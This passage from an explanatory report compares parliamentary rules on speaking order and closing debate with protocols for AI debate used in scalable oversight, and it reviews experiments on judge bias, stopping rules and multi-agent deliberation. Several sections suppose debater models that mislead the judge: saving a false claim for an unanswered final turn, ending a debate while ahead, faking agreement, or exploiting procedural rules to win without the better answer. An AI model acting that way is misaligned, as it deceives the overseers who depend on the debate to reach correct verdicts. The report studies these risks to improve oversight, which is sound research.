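Simultaneous turns slow the exchange. Six sequential turns can form a chain of six arguments, each answering the one before it, but six simultaneous turns make only three rounds, so the longest chain is three. A chain of six would take twelve simultaneous turns, and at 150 words a turn the judge would have to read 1,800 words instead of 900. Simultaneous turns also leave both closing arguments unanswered, so each side can save a misleading claim for the end.

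Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that this disadvantage is small for models with no training in debate. It could be much larger for debaters that have learned to use their replies well, since the theoretical case for alternating turns depends on a debater hearing a claim before choosing how to test it. For the same reason, a protocol needs sequential turns if one debater picks a step of the other's argument for the judge to check.

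For debates between two fixed answers, simultaneous turns seem the better default as long as there are enough rounds for each side to answer the other's main points. When a debate depends mostly on direct replies, sequential turns are worth their asymmetry.

### Randomizing or reversing the order

Choosing the first speaker at random is the easiest remedy. It stops the order from systematically favoring one answer, though it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. This matters in experiments as well as in training. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they ran a debate in only one order. In such a test, a judge that preferred the first answer would look more accurate than it was.

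An assembly could also give up the mover's priority and draw lots for the first speech. Both sides would have an equal chance, but one side would still get whatever advantage came with speaking first.

Running each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time, shows which verdicts depend on the order. Khan and colleagues did this by showing the judge the same arguments in both orders, which doubles the amount of judging. Sequential debates also need a new set of arguments for the second run, so debaters have to write twice as many.

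The table shows what a designer could expect from two judges with different degrees of bias, assuming the two verdicts on a question are independent. The first row uses figures from Liu and colleagues' unaltered debates, and the second describes a better, hypothetical judge.

| Accuracy when correct side speaks first / second | Both verdicts right | Both wrong | Verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
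| 75% / 32% | 24% | 17% | 59% |
| 90% / 70% | 63% | 3% | 34% |

When the better judge gives the same verdict in both speaking orders, it is right about 95% of the time, and the designer can send the remaining third of the questions, where the verdicts differ, to someone else. The more biased judge's matching verdicts are right only 59% of the time. For that judge, reversing the order mainly shows that it cannot settle most of the questions.

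Reversal does not raise average accuracy by itself. If the designer settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the more biased judge would still be right 53.5% of the time, the same as with a random order. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues generated new debates in the reverse order, average accuracy did not change significantly, although the results varied slightly less. They concluded that randomizing was enough, which is reasonable for an experiment with thousands of verdicts. For one important question, a second run is worthwhile because it shows whether the first verdict depended on who went first. An assembly cannot do this because its members would remember the first debate.

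### Limiting the final reply

A designer can also keep sequential turns and restrict what the last speaker may say. Liu and colleagues let debaters offer new interpretations in their rebuttals, but only of evidence already in the debate. An assembly could adopt a similar rule for a mover's closing speech and have the chair enforce it. The 1915 rules required only that the speech stay on the question.

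Software can enforce part of this rule by checking whether a quotation has appeared before, but telling a new argument from a better explanation of an old one is harder. The rule can also hurt the honest side, because a debater with the correct answer could not use its last turn to correct a bad choice of quotations. Debaters with the correct answer had often chosen their quotations badly in the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong.

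Barring new evidence from the final turn makes sense only if the last speaker has the advantage. If the judge already favors whoever spoke first, the restriction would make the imbalance worse. A more flexible rule would allow new evidence at the end but give the opponent a short extra turn to answer it. The software could grant that turn whenever the final argument contained a new quotation, and limit the answer to that quotation so the debate does not restart.

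## Who may close the debate, and when

Rules about the last turn depend on someone deciding which turn is last. The designer of an AI debate usually decides this before the debate starts, while members of an assembly decide during the debate by adopting a motion to end it and vote. Robert's Rules calls this motion the "previous question," an old name that doesn't refer to any earlier question, and the Standard Code calls it "closing debate."

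### The closing motion

Many people believe that debate must stop as soon as a member shouts "Question!" According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the official Robert's Rules site, it takes more than that:

1. A member asks for the floor and waits for the chair to grant it.
2. The member moves the previous question.
3. Another member seconds the motion.
4. The chair takes a vote on it without debate.
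5. If at least two-thirds vote in favor, the members vote on the original proposal straight away. If not, the debate goes on.

Only votes cast count, so the ayes must be at least double the noes. In the club where 30 members favor a bake sale and 10 oppose it, the supporters can end the debate by themselves. If 14 of the 40 opposed the sale, the 26 supporters would be one vote short. A minority of a third or less can therefore prolong the debate only if some of the majority also want it to continue.

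Robert required a two-thirds vote to close debate because closing it suspends every member's right to full discussion. In *Art. VII. Debate*, he added that ordinary societies depend too much on harmony to let a bare majority force a final vote. In Congress, a bare majority of the House could close debate, while the Senate had no motion for closing it, even by a two-thirds vote. Members may not debate the closing motion, because Robert barred debate on any motion that suspends a rule.

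The chair cannot close a debate alone. When the discussion seems finished, the chair asks, "Are you ready for the question?" and waits. If nobody rises to speak, the chair calls the vote. A member who rises promptly can still reopen the debate until both the ayes and the noes have voted. If the chair rushed the vote when a member was already trying to speak, the vote is void even if the result has been announced.

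The Standard Code's version, "close debate and vote immediately", also needs a second and a two-thirds vote and allows no debate. The second edition came out in September 2023, according to AIP Communicator (2024), the magazine of the American Institute of Parliamentarians. Egbert and Armstrong list three changes that affect closing:

- Members can amend the closing motion to change which proposals it covers. If someone has proposed moving the bake sale to Sunday, for example, they can close debate on the date and keep discussing the sale.
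- Motions to limit or extend debate are no longer debatable.
- After debate closes, members may still ask about procedure but may not ask factual questions, which could easily reopen the argument.

Practice takes time to catch up with rule changes. The American Medical Association's *Parliamentary Procedures*, a guide for its resident physicians at the 2026 annual meeting, still describes the motion to limit debate as debatable.

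The association also has its own requirement that members must have heard both sides on each item named in a motion to close debate. Without this condition, a two-thirds majority could listen only to its own speakers and then vote. The House's guarantee of 20 minutes a side served a similar purpose for proposals that nobody had debated.

### Why debaters should not have the vote

If debate closes too soon, the group may overlook relevant information and some members may not get a fair chance to speak, according to the University of Wisconsin Extension's *FAQ Closing Debate* (2015). The two-thirds vote guards against both, since members who still have something to learn or say can vote to continue. In an AI debate, the only harm that matters is that the judge may miss relevant information.

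Letting the debaters vote on when to close the debate would not help the judge. With only two voters, a two-thirds majority requires both to agree. When one wants to stop, the other usually has a reason to continue, so the debate would run to its limit. If either debater could close it alone, the one who was ahead would do so. Alice could make a false claim that brought the judge to 70% in her favor, then end the debate before Bob could refute it.

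A debater can safely have the power to end the exchange if ending it leads to a check of a disputed claim instead of a verdict based on the judge's current impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes a form of doubly-efficient debate that works this way. Alice claims that a computation involving chance outputs yes at least two-thirds of the time. She goes through it step by step, stating the probability of each next result. Bob can abort at any step. The verifier then checks only the probability he disputes, and whoever is right about it wins. Bob gains nothing by aborting merely because he is ahead, since he loses if the disputed claim is correct.

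Most debates in ordinary language do not reduce to a single claim that a judge can check, so someone has to decide when the judge has heard enough.

### Fixing the number of rounds

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which a designer can choose by experiment. Xu and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions before their study of models that discuss and vote. Accuracy and agreement rose mostly between the first and fourth rounds, so they used four. A debate before a judge might need fewer rounds, since later turns rarely changed a verdict in experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

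A fixed number of rounds treats both sides alike and makes experiments easy to compare. But easy questions then get as many rounds as hard ones, and the debaters know in advance which turn will go unanswered. Letting the judge decide when to stop could avoid both problems if the judge is good at telling when another round is worthwhile.

### A judge who pays for each round

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let judges choose whether to end or continue a debate, and penalized them for continuing. The only model it used was GPT-4, so as a test of AI debaters it is now mainly of historical interest. But its main debates were between people, and it remains a rare study of how human judges use the power to end a debate.

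The 19 participants were mostly members of New York University's debate team, along with six of the researchers. As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, they argued for a correct answer or a tempting wrong one about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read. The researchers assigned sides at random. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and said how likely each answer seemed.
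2. Both debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously.
3. The judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and could add comments or questions.
4. The judge either ended the debate or asked for another round, in which debater A wrote first and debater B second.
5. The judge and the debaters repeated the last two steps until the judge stopped.

Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had checked against the story. The judge saw the two speeches only after both were finished. Otherwise, a long wait could have revealed which debater was lying, because the liar often needed more time to write.

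The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm measures information in bits. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who is certain and right scores 0, minus any charges. A judge who is certain and wrong has an infinitely bad score. On average, judges do best by reporting what they really believe.

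Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. If extra rounds had lowered the score, a debater who expected to lose could have done better by arguing badly and losing quickly.

In the consultancy version, one person argued for an answer that was right half the time, with twice as much space per turn. The judge could again stop after any round. GPT-4 replaced the debaters in one further version and the consultant in another.

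| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Bits gained per round | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Human debate was more accurate than human consultancy and about two-thirds as long. The ten-point difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates began and the group of participants changed. With GPT-4, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater that often repeated quotations, and as a consultant it defended wrong answers badly, whereas human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the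 judge 40% of the time.

Judges were free to stop but mostly asked for more rounds, and the scores show that they often continued too long. Answering 50% and stopping immediately would have scored −1, better than the average for every version except human debate. In the other three versions, a round carried a 0.05 penalty and added 0.01 bits or less.

### What another round is worth

Suppose a judge is 80% sure that Alice is right, and expects another round to raise that to 90% with probability 2/3 or lower it to 60% with probability 1/3. The average must still be 80%, because a judge who expected to become more confident in Alice on average should already be more confident.

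The expected score at each level of confidence shows what the round is worth:

| Confidence in Alice | Expected score before charges |
|---|---|
| 80% (stop now) | −0.722 |
| 90% | −0.469 |
| 60% | −0.971 |
| After another round, on average | −0.636 |

At 80%, for example, the expected score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.722. The round raises the expected score from −0.722 to −0.636, a gain of about 0.09 bits. The judge should continue if the penalty for a round is 0.05, as it was for Michael and colleagues, and stop if it is 0.10.

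Yet this extra round can't change the verdict. The judge will choose Alice at either 90% or 60%, and so will be right 80% of the time with or without the round. The round is useful only if someone uses the probabilities, perhaps by sending every case below 70% to an expert. A designer who will use only the verdict should run rounds that might reverse it. If the next round would instead lead to 95% with probability 3/4 or 35% with probability 1/4, the judge would switch to Bob in the second case, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 87.5%.

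A judge who looks only one round ahead can also stop too early. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the judge learns little until after Bob's fourth and last choice. A judge who expected to learn nothing from the next round would therefore stop before the question was settled. One who planned for the whole debate would readily accept a 0.20 penalty for four rounds.

At a penalty of 0.05 bits per round, a 30-round debate about the primes up to a billion would lose 1.5 bits. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one bit, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once a debate runs longer than 20 rounds. A penalty that seems modest for an argument about a short story would therefore rule out some of the long debates in which honesty should win in theory. Counting how much of the transcript the judge must inspect, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the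 judge can skip most of a long exchange.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised what is now statisticians' standard method for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. His test chooses between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other, and multiplies the ratios together. The tester stops when the product passes either of two boundaries, which depend on the acceptable error rates. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the boundaries are 19 to 1 in favor and 19 to 1 against, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. If the observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

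Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied the test to three models that discuss a question and can change their answers. After each round, a judge model scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The test then checks whether the scores look more like those of models that have converged or models that have not.

In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 is about 111 times more likely if the models have converged, so the discussion stops after one round. A score of 0.20 is about 51 times more likely if they have not, so the discussion also stops, but with a finding of no consensus that the designer can pass to a stronger model or a person. A score of 0.65 is only about 4.5 times more likely if the models have converged, so the discussion continues. A second 0.65 in a row raises that to about 20 times, which is just enough to stop. If the scores don't settle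 the question either way within eight rounds, the software stops the discussion anyway and labels the answer a best effort.

Each round of a conversation builds on the last, so the independence that Wald assumed doesn't hold. In Morandi's simulations, moderately strong dependence between rounds raised the error rates from under 2% to about 7%. That increase is tolerable, but the trial with real models exposed a much more serious problem.

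For that trial, Morandi fitted the test to whether the group's answer was right, using 40 questions from each of two benchmarks. On GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems, the average agreement score was 0.85 when the group was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. The test stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds and used about a quarter as many model calls as a fixed five-round discussion. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the average score was 0.93 when the group was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so agreement was not evidence that an answer was right. Without a useful difference in scores, the test ran to its eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions and used twice as many model calls as five fixed rounds.

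Accuracy barely depended on when the debate stopped. On GSM8K, it was 97.0% with the test and 99.0% with five rounds, and on MMLU it was 94.2% and 93.8%, differences small enough to be chance. A single vote with no discussion scored 99.0% and 94.4%, so discussion did not improve accuracy for models this strong on questions this easy.

Debaters with assigned sides never agree, so the designer of an AI debate would have to apply the test to the judge's probability. A judge who starts at 50% and stops on reaching 95% is in effect using Wald's 19-to-1 boundary. The error rate will be 5% only if a judge who reports 95% is right 95% of the time. In the debates Michael and colleagues studied, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. A designer should therefore set the boundary by judges' measured accuracy rather than the probability they report.

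Debaters also have a stake in when the debate ends, unlike the source of Wald's observations. A debater who knows that the judge will stop at 95% has an incentive to reach that threshold before the opponent can reply. Morandi acknowledges that an agent could fake agreement to end a discussion on a wrong answer, but did not test the method against such an agent.

### Agreement, confidence and repetition

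When models both speak and vote, the software can stop the discussion once enough of them agree, which is the nearest AI equivalent of a vote to close debate. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared several versions of this rule, with three, five or seven models and up to five rounds. One version ended the debate at a bare majority and another at unanimity. A third used entropy, a measure of how widely the votes are spread, and allowed more spread in larger groups.

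With seven models choosing among four answers, the entropy formula would end the debate at a 4–3 split but continue it at 4–2–1, because the models still support three answers. A two-thirds rule would continue the debate in both cases. The rules differ because the two-thirds rule is meant for an assembly, where a minority of three out of seven has a claim to be heard, while the entropy rule only measures whether opinion has settled.

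No rule was best in every setting. Unanimity did best with five models on MMLU, a bare majority did best on yes-or-no reasoning questions, and entropy did best in most seven-model groups on a harder exam with ten options per question. On questions about contracts, GPT-5-mini, the most capable model in the study, scored 83.4% alone and at most 80.6% in a group of three copies.

Bilgin and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that depends on the judge. A judge model scored the arguments after each of two rounds, and an answer was accepted if it scored highest both times. This helped some of the weaker models, but the judge was stronger than those models, so the gain may have come more from its judgment than from the stopping rule.

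Research on single models gives further reason to distrust steady or confident answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models and five benchmarks, stopping a model's reasoning at the first sign that it had settled on an answer would have produced a wrong answer 44% of the time when the sign was high confidence and 64% of the time when it was the same answer three times in a row. Some of those answers would have been wrong after the full reasoning too, so the figures overstate the harm done by stopping. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) cautions that a model may repeat an answer while the reasoning behind it is still incomplete.

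A model's stated confidence can be useless as a signal. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model reviewed its own answers until its confidence reached a set threshold. Its initial confidence was so high that it stopped after its first answer at thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, although only about four in five answers were right. A judge model that was this confident from the start would end every debate after the opening statements.

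Repetition is another obvious cue, and members of an assembly often move to close when speakers start repeating earlier points. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measured how closely each argument in eight-turn debates between models resembled an earlier one. Among the most similar tenth of pairs, 28.5% were redundant, 35% were rebuttals, which naturally use the words of the claim they answer, and 36.5% refined or extended an earlier point. Software that stopped a debate when the wording became familiar would therefore cut off more rebuttals than repetitions.

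Lai also looked for a point where debates could end early. For 20 of the motions, a judge model rated the debate after four, six and eight turns. The arguments scored about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and later turns brought no detectable improvement. Early repetition did not reliably predict which debates would still improve. The result does not show that four turns are enough, because the sample was small and scores that start so high have little room to rise. The judge was also rating the quality of the arguments, and these motions had no correct answer.

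### Training a model to stop

A designer can train a model to decide when to close the debate instead of choosing a signal. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read each round of a discussion and either let it continue or stop it and give the final answer. Two copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, discussed each question for up to five rounds. Training rewarded the moderator for stopping once either copy had found the right answer, for continuing if neither had, and for answering correctly when it stopped.

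Despite its name, the moderator has more power than a chair because it ends the discussion on its own authority and then decides the question, as a judge does. Hu and colleagues separated these two jobs to see which mattered. The table averages their results over five benchmarks, weighted equally.

| Who decides when to stop | Who gives the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained moderator | Trained moderator | 57.3% |
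| Trained moderator | Untrained judge model | 54.1% |
| Trained moderator | Majority vote | 52.3% |
| Nobody (always three rounds) | Trained moderator | 51.9% |
| Untrained moderator | Untrained moderator | 52.7% |

Training the moderator only to choose when to stop, or only to answer well, achieved little of the improvement that came from training both. This suggests that a good stopping point depends on who will judge the debate so far, and that a stopping rule tuned for one judge may not suit another.

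The untrained moderator tended to use nearly all five rounds, much like the human judges who stayed too long in consultancies. The trained moderator stopped sooner, so the right answer came up less often. On 500 MMLU questions, it came up before the end in 351 discussions, compared with 385 for the untrained moderator. But the trained moderator then missed that answer only 15 times, while the untrained one missed it 77 times, so the trained moderator finished with more right answers, 336 to 308.

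The method would need a different reward in an AI debate. When the debaters are assigned opposing answers, the right one is present from the first turn, so a moderator trained with the original reward would learn to stop immediately. A designer would have to reward accurate verdicts and penalize each extra round, as Michael and colleagues did with people. The models in this experiment were also small, and they were trying to reach the right answer together, so none of them was trying to make the moderator stop at the wrong moment.

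### A minimum hearing

The most dangerous time to stop a debate is just after a persuasive turn that nobody has answered. Suppose debaters open convincingly 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. If a judge starts out 50% confident that Alice is right, a convincing opening from her should raise that only to 60%. Suppose also that Bob's reply appears to refute a false argument 70% of the time and a true one 10% of the time. Alice's chance of being right then falls to 18% if his reply appears to succeed and rises to 82% if it doesn't. Waiting for the reply therefore raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 82%.

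A judge who decides when to close the debate may still close it before hearing Bob. If the judge takes Alice's opening at face value, their confidence might jump to 95%. Reaching complete certainty from there would add only 0.29 bits of information, compared with 0.97 from 60%, so the judge sees little reason to hear Bob. A stopping rule based on the judge's confidence therefore gives the least protection against the most misleading arguments.

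Michael and colleagues found signs that judges sometimes close debates too early. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong (about six of roughly 24), the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8% (about two), the judge had switched answers and stopped at once, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. The researchers did not report a matching analysis of correct verdicts, so we don't know how often a quick stop does no harm. If waiting had corrected all eight errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

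Their remedy is to make the judge wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of answer. The first requirement resembles the American Medical Association's rule that members must hear both sides before closing debate, but it goes further. In the debates that ended after one round, the judge had heard both sides' openings, but neither side had answered the other. The useful condition for letting a judge close is that both sides have replied, which takes two complete rounds whether the debaters write simultaneously or in sequence.

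Stopping only at the end of a round prevents a debater from winning because the judge left before the opponent's turn. In a sequential debate, however, the second speaker still finishes every round, so the last argument goes unanswered. The extra round after a change of answer helps by giving the first speaker a reply whenever the second speaker's final turn has just reversed the verdict.

A judge who keeps changing sides could prolong the debate indefinitely, so the rule also needs a maximum length. When a debate reaches it, the software should record that the judge was undecided, as Morandi's software does for discussions that reach no boundary. Otherwise, people could mistake the judge's last answer for a settled one.

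A minimum hearing can reduce accuracy, as extra rounds did for some weak judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The drawback of requiring two rounds is still small, and the case for requiring them is stronger when training rewards debaters for winning, because a debater can then learn to exploit an early stop that an untrained one would never notice.

To compare stopping rules without running new debates for each one, a designer can run every debate to its maximum length, ask the judge for a probability after each round, and apply each rule to the same transcripts. Bilgin and colleagues similarly tested their rules on the same discussions. This comparison cannot show how debaters would adapt to a rule. A debater trained under a rule that lets the judge stop after two rounds will learn to put its most persuasive material in those rounds, so the rules that do best on recorded debates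 also need testing in training.

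## Trials of assembly-like procedure among AI systems

An assembly adopts its speaking limits, speaking order and rules for closing debate together, and a rule that has little effect alone may matter as part of the set. The idea of putting the whole set into software predates AI debate. According to the Public Sphere Project, Douglas Schuler proposed in a 1996 book that Robert's Rules could make online discussions more productive. Recent experiments with AI systems are modeled more on the general structure of an orderly meeting than on the rules in any manual.

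### Turning Robert's Rules into a program

In *Formalizing Robert's Rules of Order*, Prakken (1997) began translating the manual into logic that a computer could apply. The resulting program was meant to be part of Zeno, which Gordon's *Computational Dialectics* describes as a system for supporting group discussion, argument and decisions. Prakken presented the method at more length in *Rules of Order for Electronic Group Decision Making*, written for a volume due in 1998 or 1999.

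His model treats a meeting as a series of states, and each procedural act can change one state into the next. One of its rules is that when the chair states a debatable motion, the motion is open to debate in the next state. In the bake sale example, a member who starts arguing before the president has repeated the motion is therefore out of order. The program had to answer three questions:

1. Does an act violate the rules?
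2. How does it change the current state of the meeting?
3. How can a member obtain a particular procedural result?

A program also has to represent what an act leaves unchanged. If someone asks a question during the debate, the bake sale motion is still pending, but that does not follow from logic alone. Prakken solved this by keeping a running record of such facts. The program looks them up there and changes them only when an act affects them.

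It was harder to decide what the program should do when people wanted to break the rules. Prakken asked how a system could let its users violate the procedure, and how they could set the procedure aside when they needed to. Software that blocked every improper act would be stricter than a real meeting, where members can overlook a mistake or vote to suspend a rule.

*Software support for face-to-face parliamentary procedure* (Dahlstrom and Shanks, 2006) describes Parliament, a program in which an operator enters each event as it happens and a projector shows the meeting which motions are pending and which are in order. Its rules came from Prakken's formalization, according to the program's *CurrentStatus* page. A checkbox labeled "ignore rules" lets the operator record an improper act so that the program can keep tracking the meeting.

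Dahlstrom and Shanks tried it with a graduate student council in San Diego. The screen was behind the chair, who therefore could not see when it was wrong. They insisted that the chair remain in charge because many rules depend on judgment, but thought a computer might be better at enforcing time limits, a task people find awkward.

Neither project used AI systems as debaters. An AI debate is easier for software to run, because there are few rules to enforce and the software can reject an overlong turn and request another. Prakken's third question is the worrying one, because advice on how to obtain a procedural result helps an inexperienced club member, but a debater trained to win would look for such results itself. The 1915 manual's main table lists 45 motions, and each one that a protocol copied would add another possible way to win without having the better answer.

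Prakken later modeled a setting much closer to AI debate. In this 2008 model of court disputes, which Prakken summarizes in *Abstracts*, two adversaries argue and a neutral adjudicator then decides. While they argue, the adjudicator can rule on what evidence to admit and which side has to prove a point. An assembly's chair has no such power over the merits of an argument.

### Rules for participants who may cheat

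Robert's Rules constrain the form of a debate, not its content. Syed and colleagues point out that people can therefore accept a rule about who speaks next without agreeing about what the speaker will say, so agreements on procedure survive disputes about substance. They apply the same idea to choosing which arguments voters see before an online poll, using a formula that counts endorsements and links between arguments but ignores their content. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) likewise compares rules of order to the algorithms that decide "who says what when" in large online discussions.

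Syed and colleagues tested the formula in about 17,000 simulated civic polls with artificial voters, not in AI debates. In one attack, a coalition flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, and the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34%. When the formula weighted the links between arguments by how many different people had made them, the share fell to 44%.

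Counting people instead of contributions therefore recovered some of the loss, but this works only if nobody can invent extra people, as the simulations assumed. That assumption fits AI systems poorly. Anyone can run more copies of a model, so a limit for each speaker would be easy to evade in a discussion open to any number of models. In an AI debate, the limit applies to each side, so running extra copies gives no advantage.

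Other software also limits individual speakers. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes video meetings where people queue for 45-second turns. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, but must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. The speaker's clock stops during an interruption, whereas the 1915 rules count the interruption as part of the speaker's time. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), where language models plan a group trip, one setting gives every participant a turn before anyone gets another, which is nearly the same as Robert's condition on second speeches. Another setting lets a model pass if it has nothing to say.

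### A "Senate Debate" before a judge

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) tested whether a formal debate helps to choose the best of several answers. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted an answer to 270 questions that tested facts, reasoning or specialist knowledge. In "Senate Debate", a separate model defended each draft with an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing argument, and GPT-4o then picked a winner. In the baseline, GPT-4o compared the five drafts directly, without a debate. In two other methods, a model ranked the drafts or scored them against a list of criteria.

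| Method | Share of wins | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks directly | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Senate Debate | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Ranking | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring against criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |

The debate used two and a half times as many tokens as the baseline and did no better on hard questions. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. Even when the five models disagreed most, the debate won only 15.1% of the time.

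These figures are win rates judged by GPT-4o, not measures of accuracy, so the comparison is partly circular. Suppose GPT-4o would have picked draft A on its own but picked draft B because of the debate. When it then compared the two drafts without the debate, it would tend to prefer A again, so the debate would lose even if it had corrected a mistake.

Self-preference probably does not explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated the evaluation and agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, which would still leave the baseline ahead on about 64% of questions. The four shares total 100%, so a method exactly as good as the others would win about 25% of the time, not 50%.

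In the Senate Debate, GPT-4o acts as judge and no senators vote. AI debate is meant to help a judge oversee models more capable than itself, but GPT-4o was more capable than the models whose answers it judged. Kaushal and Singh also did not vary the order or number of the three speeches, so the experiment cannot show whether a different order or number would have done better. With five defenders, at least some speeches had to promote an inferior draft.

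### Typed moves and a guaranteed decision

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system much more like a meeting. Four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash discuss a problem together. One frames the problem, one explores options, one challenges them and one combines the results. Every contribution must belong to one of 14 types, such as proposing, challenging or updating one's own view. The software rejects any contribution that doesn't fit and prompts the model for another, much as a chair rules a motion out of order.

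A session begins with each model writing its proposals privately, so that the first speaker cannot sway the rest. The models then challenge and revise the options, and score the ones that remain. The session ends if one option is far enough ahead, has enough support or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise there is another round, though the models cannot add new options in the last one. If the models have not converged after two rounds, a series of tie-breaking rules picks the winner, and as a last resort the model that combines results chooses between the top two.

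This procedure always produces a decision, but 51% of sessions needed the tie-breaking rules to reach one. The final record also includes remaining objections, the conditions for reopening the question and, in 98% of cases, a minority report. Prakash says the procedure guarantees a fair ending but not a true answer, and Robert saw votes the same way.

The experiment covered 45 tasks, including software design, policy and risk analysis. In "hidden-profile" tasks, a good answer has to combine information spread across several perspectives. Routine tasks with an obvious approach served as a control. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored the results from 1 to 10 for qualities such as completeness and reasoning.

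| Method | All tasks | Hidden-profile | Routine | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four separate answers, a judge picks one | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Four models in free discussion | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| Four models with typed moves | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, the structured meeting scored 0.95 points higher than free discussion, a statistically significant difference. Nearly two-thirds of that difference came from the ten software design tasks, where free discussion did unusually badly. On the other 30, the gap was about half a point. The structured meeting also used 25 times as many tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more work rather than from following rules.

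A single model did better overall than the structured meeting, at less than a sixtieth of the cost. The meeting significantly outperformed the single model only on the hidden-profile tasks, and there were just five of those. Meetings have the most to offer on such tasks, since each member of an assembly may know something that the others don't.

Prakash also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. The full system scored 8.24 on average, compared with 8.61 without the special roles, 8.32 without the types of move and 8.33 without the closing procedure. None of the differences was significant, and the reduced versions ran on only 25 tasks, so a different mix of tasks could account for the differences. The results therefore give no reason to copy any particular rule. The models were also working together, and the scores measured the quality of a report, not whether a weaker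 judge could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Who hears whom, and who stays silent

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) isolated the effect of the speaking rules by keeping the models and prompts the same. Three models, gpt-oss-20B and two small ones with about three billion parameters each, discussed how 20 world events might have affected American inflation. They repeated each two-round discussion five times and mostly spoke in random order, which limits the influence of a fixed first speaker.

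The study counted how often a model explicitly took a position on another model's view. It also measured how much the spread of the three forecasts narrowed between the rounds, on a scale from 0 for no narrowing to 1 for complete agreement.

| What a model can see | Turns that respond to another model | Narrowing of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns in the same round | 32% | 0.43 |
| Turns from the previous round | 28% | 0.36 |
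| Turns from the previous round, with the lowest-rated model silenced | 26% | 0.65 |
| No other model's turns | not applicable | 0.33 |

The rules in the top two rows resemble sequential and simultaneous turns, and their results did not differ significantly. But the rules differed in memory as well as timing. Models that could see the current round could not see the previous one, whereas the second speaker in an AI debate normally sees everything said so far.

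Silencing the lowest-rated model appeared to produce much more agreement, but that may be an effect of the measurement. Suppose the models forecast rises of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 points, and the software silences the one that forecast 0.6. If its forecast drops out of the final round, the spread falls by more than 90% even though no model has changed its forecast. Forecasts also narrowed by 0.33 on average when the models could not see one another, partly because the measure counts any widening as zero.

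Zargari Marandi did not measure the accuracy of the forecasts or the drawbacks of each rule. Silencing a participant also conflicts with the assembly's practice of giving priority to members who have not spoken. With only two debaters, silencing one would leave the other's argument unanswered.

### Letting the two sides agree

An assembly that wants to discuss a question without its usual speaking limits can go into committee of the whole, as described earlier. What the members agree on there is only a recommendation, which they then vote on under the ordinary rules, so working out a proposal is separate from deciding on it.

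*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation with two models and a judge. Each model first answers a question independently. If the answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point where the two conflict, and says whose argument is stronger on each. It can then keep its answer or adopt the other model's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives the final answer.

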